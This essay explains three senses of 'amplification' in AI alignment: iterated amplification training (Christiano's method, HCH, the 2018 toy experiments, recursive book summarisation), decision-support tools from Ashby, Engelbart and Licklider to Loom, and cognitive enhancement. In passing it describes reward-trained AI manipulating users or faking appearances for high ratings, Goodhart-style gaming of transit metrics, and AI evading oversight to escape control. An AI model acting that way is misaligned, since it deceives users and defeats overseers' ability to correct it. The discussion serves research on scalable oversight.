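# Three meanings of "human amplification" in AI alignment

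## What amplification means and where the word came from

In AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what the people they serve want, "amplification" is the name of three different projects. They share the name because each is meant to make alignment easier, or failure less dangerous, by increasing what humans can do. One does this through the training of an AI system, another through the tools a person uses, and the third through changes to the person's brain.

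Iterated amplification is a way of training an AI. A person, or a model of that person, answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the AI, the AI learns to give those answers by itself, and the process repeats with copies of the improved AI. In *Capability amplification*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but whose question-answering system replies "I don't know." The person then asks it smaller questions, such as how to measure solubility, how much salt will dissolve in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar will (2 kilograms). From those replies the person can work out that sugar is about six times more soluble. Researchers use "decomposition" for splitting up the question and "distillation" for the later step, in which one fast model learns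 to reproduce the output of the slower process.

Decision support covers tools that improve a person's judgement but leave the decision to them. For example, a couple choosing between two mortgages might compare them in a spreadsheet, because without it they would be guessing. They see that the one with the lower monthly payment costs more over twenty-five years, and then decide which to take.

Cognitive enhancement raises a person's own mental ability by genetic, pharmacological or neural means. Drinking coffee before an exam is a mild, everyday example. The proposals that matter for alignment are much stronger, up to gene editing. Their advocates want to make people smarter regardless of what tools they have.

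| Meaning | What changes | What comes out | Who has the added ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | An AI model, through training on answers that a person gave with the model's help | A more capable AI model | The model, whether or not the person is still there |
| Decision support | The tools and methods around a person | A better decision, which the person makes | The person and the tools together |
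| Cognitive enhancement | The person's brain | A person who thinks better | The person |

Most of the trouble with the word "amplification" comes from the last column. The argument "We will stay in charge, because we will have become more capable" is fairly good if the ability is in people, but much weaker if it is in a model that people trained.

### Training signals and human control

A learning system improves by using a training signal, such as labels, demonstrations or rewards, that indicates how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go automatically. A person can show a system how to label an image or steer a robot, or judge its attempts. But no single person can demonstrate or judge tasks like setting economic policy or managing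 the security of a large computer network, because nobody can take in enough of the situation to say whether the system is performing well. Waiting years for growth figures would also be a very slow way to train a system on economic policy. Iterated amplification is a proposal for producing a training signal on tasks like these.

Human control means that people make the decisions that matter, can check the reasons for them, and can stop or reverse them. This requires more than avoiding loss of control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside of anyone's control, which might happen if they could evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. A government could avoid this, but if its ministers signed whatever a model recommended and had no means of checking it, people would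 no longer be making the decisions.

Writers do not keep the three meanings of amplification apart. The *Intelligence Amplification* page on LessWrong, a forum with much alignment discussion, lists a post on raising adult intelligence by gene editing directly above one on using GPT-3, an early large language model, to augment human intelligence. On the same forum, TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* uses the phrase for improving human brains themselves. Philosophers mix the meanings too. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) defines cognitive enhancement as "the amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind" through internal or external information-processing systems, which includes tools such as spreadsheets. The handbook chapter *Cognition Enhancement* (2011) does distinguish "conventional" means, such as education and external devices,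 from "unconventional" ones, such as drugs, gene therapy and neural implants. For questions of control, only the unconventional means should count as amplification, because a definition that includes notebooks cannot distinguish a more able person from a better-equipped one.

### Ashby's amplifier

The phrase goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he asked whether people of ordinary intelligence could build a machine that solves problems beyond any human mind. He was thinking mainly of social and economic problems. "We have built a civilization beyond our understanding," he wrote, and he thought it was getting out of hand.

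In the founding paper on intelligence amplification, Ashby treated improving the human stock as a mistake to avoid. He thought the instinctive response of looking for a Napoleon or an Archimedes could give little, since intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He compared his contemporaries with the Romans, who he supposed must sometimes have considered breeding stronger slaves for engineering jobs that demanded enormous strength. He called such plans "misdirected," since the great increase in power came when Watt turned from muscles to the energy in nature. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower available, while his own body provides about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million.

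To build an amplifier, Ashby needed a measurable notion of intelligence. He settled on selection, in which getting an answer means picking it from a set of possibilities. Producing the possibilities is trivial. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes 13 symbols. If each symbol can be any of 50 characters, there are 50¹³, or roughly 2⁷³, possible strings, so about 73 binary digits are enough to identify the right one. If the left and right turns of a colliding air molecule are read as binary digits, then by his calculation the molecules in every cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation over a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child will also write it eventually, but is just as ready to write that the sum equals 2. Learning mathematics enables the child to stop writing the false versions.

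Ashby used the example of a stoker to answer the objection that a machine can do no more than its designer, because it can select only what the designer made it to select. One man shovelling coal keeps all the wheels of a factory turning, without breaking the law of conservation of energy. Yet a medieval engineer who understood levers and pulleys might have said, just as confidently, that no machine worked by a man could give out more work than the man put in. The stoker uses a little energy to lift coal into the furnace, and the burning coal releases a great deal more. The coal's energy is separate from the stoker's, so the size of his effort does not determine the size of the result.

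Selection can work in the same way. Choosing one item from N is a selection of log₂N bits. Ashby imagines that he wants a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a selection of log₂2, or 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of log₂50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Ashby's single bit therefore determined a selection more than fifteen times its size. The directory and the secretary's labour supplied the difference, as the coal does for the stoker.

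Ashby's solving machine takes the delegation further. The designer first lists the conditions that society should meet. Ashby's examples are fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week, and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The designer then couples the economy to a device that keeps sending random changes into it and can come to rest only when those conditions hold. The combined system can settle only where both of its parts can settle, so if it settles at all, the conditions are met. Ashby had a small working example in the homeostat, four interacting boxes of components with four needles that had to stay at their central positions. He gave it about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without knowing which would restore stability. The machine rejected state after state "without further reference to the designer" and found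 combinations that worked.

Blind search of this kind could take absurdly long, and half of the paper deals with that problem. Suppose a solution has a thousand components, with a hundred options for each. Trying every combination at one per second would take a number of years with nearly two thousand digits. If each component can be settled separately, there are only 100,000 options to try, which takes a little over a day. Ashby thought that social and economic systems probably do break up into parts to some extent, though he granted that the question needed more work. Sixty years later, iterated amplification relies on a similar assumption, that hard questions can be broken into easier ones.

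The plumber and economy examples differ in a way that matters a lot for alignment. A directory lists one number for Green, so the secretary has nothing to decide. But many possible societies have low unemployment, little violence and family incomes above £500, and some of them are places where nobody would want to live. The machine stops at the first one it reaches, so anything people care about but didn't put in the three-line list is left to chance.

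### Engelbart changes his mind

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) is a report to the US Air Force on how computers might help people think. In it, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, recalls several joking suggestions that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier." He rejected the term at first because he thought the only hope lay in a better match between existing human intelligence and the problems it had to deal with, "rather than in making man more intelligent." This is an odd reason to reject Ashby's phrase, because Ashby had dismissed the idea of breeding abler people before he described his machine. Six years later, at least one careful reader already took the phrase to mean cognitive enhancement.

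Engelbart changed his mind because of an argument about where intelligence comes from. When a computer does something that looks clever, a programmer can trace it from the program's statements to basic machine commands, a designer can trace those to hardware units and logic circuits, an engineer can trace the circuits to transistors, and a physicist can go further still. Each layer is more primitive than the one above, and you don't find the cleverness in any of them. He thought the most likely source was organisation, meaning simple parts arranged so that their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. He thought human intelligence arises from nerve cells in the same way. Language, tools and working methods then add further layers to the ones evolution built.

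On that view he could accept "intelligence amplification" and still deny "any attempt to increase native human intelligence." The added intelligence belongs to a system he called H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. One of his examples is an office memo. A person can plan and compose a short memo entirely in their head, but a long one takes several drafts, and pencil and paper then become part of the planning and thinking as well as the writing.

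He also tested the reverse case by fastening a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, less precise and tiring for the hand and arm. Engelbart suggested that a civilisation with no better writing tool would have kept its records differently and experimented less with complicated ideas. The experiment is weak evidence about civilisations, but it does show what he meant by locating the ability in the system, since the writer's brain was the same with or without the brick.

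The person in this system still makes the decisions. In the report, an imaginary architect works at a screen three feet across with a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk." The architect asks whether sun glare could blind drivers, and the clerk calculates that for half an hour early on midsummer mornings one window will cast a strong reflection across the road. The architect then decides what to do about the window. Engelbart mentions chemical enhancement in passing, saying that some research situations might admit "the use of special drugs," along with years of training or very expensive equipment.

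Two years earlier, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had published a similar hope under the name of symbiosis. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) looked forward to a time when "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly." This coupling would require computers that many users could share, better memory, better programming languages, and better equipment for input and output, rather than an implant. Licklider wanted to think with a machine as quickly as with a colleague. He had tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours calculating to put the data into comparable form and a few seconds seeing the answer. He studied only himself,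 and he said that the sampling was inadequate.

In this partnership people would judge the results and, "at least in the early years," set the goals. Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he preferred to concede the distant future to them and focus on the interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the symbiosis, which left fifteen to use it, though he wrote that "the 15 may be 10 or 500."

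By 1962 all three ideas were in print, and they differed in where the new ability ends up. Ashby put it in a machine that works without its maker, while Engelbart and Licklider put it in a person and a computer working together. Ashby and Engelbart both mentioned the third option, a person with a better brain, but chose not to pursue it. None of them described iterated amplification in its present form, because Ashby's machine has only the list to work from and doesn't learn from human judgement.

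### Why alignment writers took the word up again

Christiano began with the trouble with lists in 2016, when he wanted to define how a powerful AI system ought to behave. He found a problem with each of the easy definitions. The system should not simply imitate people, since they want it to improve on their abilities, or simply take the actions that look good to them, since they also want it to improve on their judgement. It should not pursue a plain target either, such as keeping a bridge from falling down, because that leaves out nearly everything else people care about, and a precise statement of their real goals "would be incredibly complicated." Ashby's three lines on unemployment, violence and income are a plain target of this sort.

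Christiano gets around the difficulty without stating the goal. In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. He proposed defining a procedure that turns a given policy into a better one, rather than defining a good policy. The procedure typically uses more computation and applies the weak policy many times, as in the salt and sugar example. He had previously called this "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification" but had given up both names as too broad. Nobody has to write down the standard for a good policy, because the person applies it when picking the smaller questions and deciding what the replies add up to.

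He saw inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behavior, as the main rival. He thought it still faced hard philosophical problems and would probably need something like amplification in practice anyway. He also thought his own idea might contain the hardest parts of the alignment problem, and he judged it less tractable than the other research problems he had described.

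Christiano and colleagues built the idea into a training method that uses no external measure of a good answer. The objective is implicit in how a person combines the answers to subquestions, which usually takes value judgements as well as facts, and the system is supposed to learn the goal along with the skill. They contrast this with the more familiar approach of specifying a reward and training a capable system to maximise it. If designers cannot measure long-term benefit to society and instead reward high user satisfaction, which is easy to measure, the system may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

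Stating what a system is for is still an open problem. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published ten years after Christiano's post, has a section called "Defining the system's purpose". This difficulty is the reason for wanting to use human judgement instead of the list. But in the method of Christiano and colleagues, people supply that judgement during training, and the finished model answers without needing the person who chose the questions and weighed the replies.

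## Iterated amplification as a way of training AI

The argument for iterated amplification starts with tasks for which the usual training signals are all inadequate. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Developers could train an AI to imitate people's judgements of such designs, but those judgements may be far from optimal. Data on the long-term results of transit systems would take ten years to arrive. So the developers may settle for a short-term measure, such as the number of passengers in the first month.

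Like user satisfaction ratings, this stand-in is subject to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An AI could raise early passenger numbers by giving away tickets and leaving no money for maintenance. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable, because it would find more tricks like this.

Iterated amplification requires less of people than judging a whole task. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short account for general readers, sets out two assumptions: people can identify the smaller parts of a task, and they can do very small instances of it themselves. For example, nobody can check the defence of a large computer network all at once, but a security engineer can divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those attacks might interact. The engineer can also tell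 whether a single line of a log file is suspicious. If both assumptions hold, small judgements like these can together provide a training signal for the whole task.

### How the training works

In iterated amplification, a human expert H answers questions with the help of several copies of X, the AI model in training. Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes H and these copies working together. X learns from their answers as it would from those of an expert working alone, except that the copies give H better help as X improves.

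Christiano and colleagues run four processes at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. Each question Q leads to a subquestion Q₁, to which X replies with A₁, and this repeats a fixed number of times before H gives a final answer A. The researchers keep the full transcript.
2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict what H does, both which subquestion H asks next and what H concludes from the replies.
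3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. This time the researchers keep only the questions and the final answers.
4. X learns from those pairs by supervised learning, meaning that it learns to produce the stored answer when it receives the question.

H′ saves the expert's time, since X needs far more examples than a person could work through. H′ needs fewer because it has less to learn. In the transit case, H′ would learn to ask about usefulness, cost and possible risks, and to weigh the replies, while X would have to learn to get from the designs to a verdict. The researchers keep collecting transcripts and updating H′ throughout training because X's replies are useless early on, when a sensible expert disregards them, but later become worth relying on. Almost everything X learns from is the output of H′, a model of H, so X learns the expert's judgement only as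 well as H′ has captured it.

At the start X answers at random, so Amplifyᴴ(X) is in effect H working alone. X learns to copy the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X to answer. X learns those harder answers too, and the process repeats. At each point H and the copies of X together do modestly better than X alone, which gives X something to learn. If all goes well, the final X answers directly, without a team, and its answers approximate those that an exponentially large team of copies of H would have given. With ten subquestions to each question, six levels of splitting would take a million copies of H at the bottom level.

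H doesn't need to see all the material. To assess the risks in a hundred-page design document, H can ask about parts of it, then about parts of those parts, until the questions concern isolated facts. The method can therefore be used on material too large for one person, but nobody is in a good position to notice a problem that shows up only when you read the whole document.

### Following one card through 64 shuffles

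The simplest of the 2018 tasks shows how the levels build on one another. It can be pictured as a machine that always shuffles 64 cards in the same way, applying a fixed rearrangement called a permutation. One shuffle moves the card at position x to position σ(x), and k shuffles move it to σᵏ(x). The problem is to find σ⁶⁴(x).

H can look up the effect of a single shuffle, so H could follow the card through 64 shuffles with 64 lookups. With X's help, H needs only two questions. H first asks where 32 shuffles send the card at position x. If X replies 40, H then asks where 32 shuffles send the card at position 40. If X replies 17, the answer is 17. In symbols, σ⁶⁴(x) = σ³²(σ³²(x)).

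This works only if X can already handle 32 shuffles. X learned those answers from an H who asked twice about 16 shuffles, and before that about 8, 4 and 2, down to the single shuffle that H can look up. Six halvings take 64 to 1. The appendix to the paper by Christiano and colleagues gives the general rule, with one more shuffle at the end when the number is odd:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

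If X can answer for any number of shuffles up to n, H can use it to answer for any number up to 2n + 1, so the range roughly doubles each round.

| Round | Numbers of shuffles H can already ask about | Numbers H can now answer for, and X then learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, by lookup | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Up to 3 | 4 to 7 |
| 3 | Up to 7 | 8 to 15 |
| 4 | Up to 15 | 16 to 31 |
| 5 | Up to 31 | 32 to 63 |
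| 6 | Up to 63 | 64 to 127 |

In real training the rounds overlap, because all four processes run at once. The experiment used 2 to 63 shuffles, so it ended with the fifth row. 64 shuffles would have taken one more round.

Distillation saves work because X has learned to answer the smaller questions immediately. Without a trained X, halving saves nothing, because each question about 32 shuffles becomes two about 16, each of those becomes two about 8, and so on until someone has done all 64 lookups.

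Mistakes also pass from one level to the next. H needs two correct replies from X to get one correct answer, and Christiano and colleagues found that H′ with X's help was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level down. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, shows how fast these mistakes can add up. If each of ten decisions has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, there is a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one does. The chapter suggests putting the same question to several copies and taking the majority answer. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time if the copies made their mistakes independently. But copies of one model tend to get the same things wrong, so the real gain would be smaller.

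### The operator Amp(M) and its limit, HCH

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the same loop more compactly. The paper calls Amp the amplification operator, and Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Training M to imitate Amp(M) produces a new model, and the step is then repeated with that model. If Mₙ is the model after n rounds, then Mₙ₊₁ approximates Amp(Mₙ).

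A fixed point of an operation is something the operation leaves unchanged, as squaring leaves 1 unchanged. A fixed point of Amp would be a model that gives the same answers as a person who consults it. Hubinger claims that training tends towards such a fixed point, called HCH.

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) defines HCH using an imaginary man named Hugh. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH." Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano considered this his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment," though he said it had plenty of problems.

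Nobody can build HCH, since, as Hubinger points out, reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. It is useful because it makes the goal of iterated amplification definite enough to argue about. People can ask what a very large tree of Hughs would answer, and whether they would like the result.

Readers of paulfchristiano's post asked how the chain of copies ever stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, so does the next Hugh, and nobody does any work. The commenter Vaniver replied that Hugh can answer the simple questions and split up the others, so each branch ends when it reaches a simple question. Another commenter, cousin_it, worried that there might be many fixed points, some of them bad. For example, HCH might return an answer that brainwashes anyone who reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no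 unique definition unless the chains of questions eventually end, and said that somebody would have to rule out the bad solutions. In the shuffling task, each question is about half the size of the one before, so the chain has to end. But a question about transit policy has no obvious size, and a subquestion can easily be as hard as the original.

It is also unclear how much such a tree could do. The same commenter proposed a finite version with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can put ten questions to the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this tree could roughly go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, but said most people weren't so optimistic. The commenter doubted it, because one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. I don't think the exchange settles the question.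 It matters a great deal because the method depends on many short pieces of thinking adding up to a long one.

### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy tasks that computer scientists already knew how to solve. One was the shuffling task. In the other four, X had to work out the value of a variable through a chain of 64 definitions, add up the values that match a wildcard pattern, find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links, or find which labelled cluster a point belongs to. A hard-coded program, not a person, played H and split the questions. When it asked a basic question, such as where one shuffle sends a card, it received the correct answer directly rather than from X.

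The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. The researchers aimed only to match supervised learning without showing X the correct answers.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 calls to the question-splitting program (for the chain of definitions) and 24,000 (for the distances). An expert would therefore have to supply much less, but the method didn't reduce computing. X still trained on an enormous number of examples, which H′ and the copies of X produced, and this took about twice as much computation per question. The researchers expected a similar reduction in the expert's work on realistic tasks, since splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering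 it alone. They also expected the number of calls to be much larger, because predicting a real expert might take a high-quality language model. Such models were scarce in 2018 but are now ordinary products, so this is mostly no longer an obstacle.

The paper acknowledges several limits of its experiments. A program stood in for the person, so the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks." All five tasks had answers that a computer could check, while the method is meant for tasks without such answers. X imitated the answers it received, but in many important uses the researchers expected to use Amplifyᴴ(X) to provide rewards and train X to maximise them. The questions X trained on already covered all the subquestions it would meet, which the designers of a real system would have to arrange.

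The most serious of these gaps is the absence of a person. The method is meant to get human judgement into the model through the way H combines replies, but combining two shuffles takes no judgement. The experiments are good evidence that the loop is stable and can progress from easy questions to hard ones, but they give no evidence that a person's view of what matters is preserved along the way.

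### How it differs from AlphaZero

Game-playing programs already used a similar loop. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, has a neural network that suggests promising moves and a slow search that looks ahead from those suggestions. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked without it. The network then learns to pick that move directly, which gives the next search better suggestions to start from. Researchers call this expert iteration. The search corresponds to Amplifyᴴ(X), and the network's learning corresponds to distillation.

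But the rules of Go determine who wins each game. If AlphaZero's search repeatedly made the same mistake, the program would lose games because of it, and training would correct the mistake. Iterated amplification has no such outside objective. Christiano and colleagues consider their main contribution to be showing that a similar loop can work when the task is defined only by how H splits questions and combines answers. OpenAI similarly notes that expert iteration strengthens an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from nothing.

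The method doesn't need an outside objective, so it can be used on transit policy, but it also lacks the safeguard that such an objective would provide. Suppose H always forgets to ask how disabled passengers would get around. X learns to compare designs without considering those passengers, and the next round builds on those comparisons. There is no lost game to reveal the mistake, so somebody has to notice it.

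### Summarising books with real people

OpenAI's first large test involving people came three years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, while GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. A fixed program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each chunk. The model then summarised those summaries in batches, typically of ten to thirteen, and repeated this until one summary covered the book.

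People supplied the training signal at every level. They first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they chose the better of two summaries by the model, which took about a third as long as writing one. A second model learned from these choices to predict which summaries people would prefer, and its predictions served as rewards for further training. At the higher levels, the model helped people to train it, because they wrote or compared summaries using its summaries of the chunks instead of reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

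For the final test, OpenAI paid people to read the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, and each wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15 per cent received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than people's.

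The mistakes show how splitting up a book can go wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the main character is asked for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. The summaries also gave some details too much space. One version of the model, trained only to imitate human summaries, devoted two of the eight sentences in its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* to a woman named Laura who had cancer.

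People rated the summaries of whole books significantly lower than any of the individual steps. During training, they had compared each summary with the text the model was working from, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. If the model dropped an important detail from a chunk, people rating the later summaries couldn't know it was missing, so they could approve of each step and still be disappointed by the final summary. More training at the higher levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the first batch of each book did about as well as one trained on every level, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than its predecessor.

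Wu and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification with two changes: a fixed program splits the task, and training starts with the smallest pieces. They also left out the final distillation, in which a single model would learn to go straight from book to summary, partly because that model would need to take in an entire book at once. Later models can do that, but people's reading time is still scarce. Four years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques "not yet evaluated on realistic tasks." That seems a little harsh on the book experiment, though it is fair if the technique requires a person to decide how to split the question.

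### Problems that do not split

The most common objection to iterated amplification is that many hard problems don't break into parts that people can work on separately. Wu and colleagues raise it against their own work on summarizing books. A detail from an early chapter of a mystery novel may not seem important until the end. A slow build-up of love or resentment may be a book's main theme even though no single sign of it is big enough to include in a chapter summary. Hubinger adds that some problems may require flashes of intuitive insight. If a tree of people can't reproduce those, a model that imitates the tree won't have them.

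Christiano and colleagues answered this in advance by comparing copies of X to human organisations. Groups often do much better than individuals, and copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees. They have no office politics or conflicting interests, because each is trained only to solve the problem it is given. They can also work one after another, which allows them to do tasks that can't be done in parallel. In the shuffled cards example, H can't ask the second question until the first reply arrives. The collaboration can also be very inefficient. If ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, X still has something better than itself to learn from.

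They also point out that X doesn't have to think in pieces. The splitting only produces training answers, and X can learn a quite different way of reaching them, including rules of thumb that consider the whole problem. This is a good reply to the objection that working in pieces would be too slow, but a weaker reply to the objection that it gives wrong answers, because X is learning to reproduce those answers, whatever method it uses.

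The point about 10 per cent depends on what happens in later rounds. If every round improves on the last by 10 per cent, 25 rounds produce more than a tenfold improvement. If the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total never gets much above 21 per cent. We can't tell from the 2018 experiments which is more likely for a question like the transit comparison, because the rule for splitting shuffles works equally well at every size.

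The comparison with organisations is also imperfect, because a company that designs a transit system employs people who spend months on it and remember what they learned when they make later decisions. Each Hugh in the tree has only a question, a day, and whatever information fits in the replies. X has an advantage over Hugh because it retains what it learned in earlier rounds, but this is general skill rather than knowledge of the particular city.

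Better questions might prevent some of the failures with books. A person who could choose what to ask would probably have asked what was happening in that chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, and would have learned about the dance. After finishing the mystery, they could go back and ask which early details pointed to the murderer. They could trace the resentment through the book by asking how the two characters treat each other in each chapter, but only if they already suspected that this was the theme. The hard part of such problems is knowing what to ask, and H has to work that out, at least until X is good enough to suggest subquestions itself.

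So I don't think the objection rules out the method, but it does limit what the method can guarantee, because a single part that nobody can split or judge may make the answer to the whole question wrong.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

Some current research, such as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), still uses the term in Christiano's sense. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) classes the method as a form of amplified oversight, in which people use AI help to judge AI output that they could not judge alone. AI-written critiques and debate between AI systems are other forms of amplified oversight. According to the paper, these methods all "bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail."

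But some of the developers who now use the name have removed the human from the method. The clearest case is Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company that says it is building "general superintelligence." Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced five open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and said the company had trained them by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification," a common longer name for the method. In the amplification step it describes, the model uses more computation to reach a better answer, for instance by reasoning at length, checking its answers or sampling several of them, without a human to choose subquestions or weigh the replies. In the distillation step, the model learns to reach the better answer without the extra computation.

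The company sees this as an advantage, arguing that models trained on human-curated data can't get far beyond the people who oversee them and that its own loop doesn't have this limit. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the approach to a 671-billion-parameter model and compared it to AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that also combined search with learning. By the company's figures, this model's chains of reasoning were 60 per cent shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model, at about the same performance. The company put the cost of training all eight of its models, including some data from people, at under $3.5 million.

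These results suggest that amplifying and distilling can make language models more capable at low cost. Deep Cogito also calls the method an "alignment strategy," but it offers no evidence for this, since its benchmarks measure ability. The comparison with AlphaGo makes the difficulty clearer. The rules of Go determined who had won AlphaGo's games, but Deep Cogito says that it doesn't restrict its method to fields like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Outside those fields, something still has to determine which answers are better, and if no person does, that depends on the model or on whatever preferences its earlier training left in it. In Christiano's version, the person supplied the aim, so removing the person removes the source of that aim as well as a limit on the model's ability.

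Other recent systems learn from a stronger model. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline for training a model to carry out tasks with software tools. A model from DeepSeek works through complex tasks, and SAGE-32B learns from 5 million records of those attempts. For every correct tool call, the developers also generated three wrong ones, such as a flight booking with a date in the past, and trained the model to recognise the errors. The teacher also writes critiques of failed attempts, from which the smaller model learns to correct itself. Because the teacher is already stronger, the student doesn't need to help produce it, so the pipeline lacks the loop that gave iterated amplification its name.

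*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) comes closer to AlphaZero. One language model both invents tasks and tries to solve them. Each task comes with a verification function, which is code that tests whether an attempt succeeded, and the model learns from the resulting rewards. These functions take the place that H had in 2018. This is a sensible way to train a model when code can test for success, but it doesn't help with the transit comparison, where no such code exists.

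People remain the source of the signal in some current work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies people with little programming experience who ask a strong model to write software for them. They can't fully specify what they want or reliably check what they get. The paper explores ways to help them guide the model. Experts then evaluate how close the result comes to what the person had in mind, and the paper treats that closeness as a measure of how well the method has amplified weak human supervision.

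## Tools that help people decide

Ashby's machine would have stopped at the first society that met its three conditions, even if that society had other faults. A person who uses a tool to compare options can still reject one that meets all the stated conditions. Suppose a city council is choosing between two transit designs, and a program estimates each design's cost, passenger numbers and journey times from every district. One design does better on every estimate, but a councillor notices that its stations have stairs and no lifts. The council can turn it down for lacking wheelchair access, even though nobody had listed that as a requirement.

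The best argument for decision support is that nobody has to get people's values into a machine. People often find out what they care about only when they see a particular option, so any list they write beforehand will be incomplete, and a model trained on their past judgements won't reflect what they have learned since. If people still make the decision, they need only better information, better forecasts and some help with their reasoning. They also have a chance to catch a tool's mistake before acting on it, which they may not get when a machine with a slightly wrong objective acts by itself.

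This case assumes that help improves people's decisions and that people who get help still judge for themselves. Researchers have tested both assumptions, often in medicine, with mixed results.

### Steering a language model

In *Cyborgism* (2023), two alignment writers who use the names NicholasKees and janus proposed that researchers should steer language models themselves instead of training them to work as autonomous assistants. They were responding to OpenAI's plan at the time to give language models more and more of alignment research while people oversaw it.

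NicholasKees and janus had in mind base models, which developers have trained only to predict text. Base models of that period drifted off the subject, lost track of long documents, did not know the date and gave answers of widely varying quality. Developers would have to correct all of this to turn one into a research assistant. But an AI that pursues goals steadily, keeps track of a long plan and understands its own situation is also much closer to one that could take control away from people. NicholasKees and janus wanted the human to supply these abilities instead. The uneven quality then becomes useful, because a researcher who wants a new idea needs only one good answer out of twenty.

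Their main example is Loom, a program that shows a model's text as a branching tree. A researcher might type "The real problem with this proposal is" and ask for eight continuations. Six are commonplace. The researcher follows the seventh for a few paragraphs, sees that it leads nowhere, and goes back to try the eighth. The model writes the text, but the researcher chooses which branches to continue, so, as they put it, "the human is the only one steering."

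By Ashby's measure, choosing one of eight continuations supplies only three bits of selection, and the model determines everything else in the paragraph. The researcher can only follow branches the model offers. This is fairly harmless if the branches vary widely, as the authors expect with a base model. But if later training has given the model preferences, all eight may lean the same way, and a person who sees only those eight can't easily notice.

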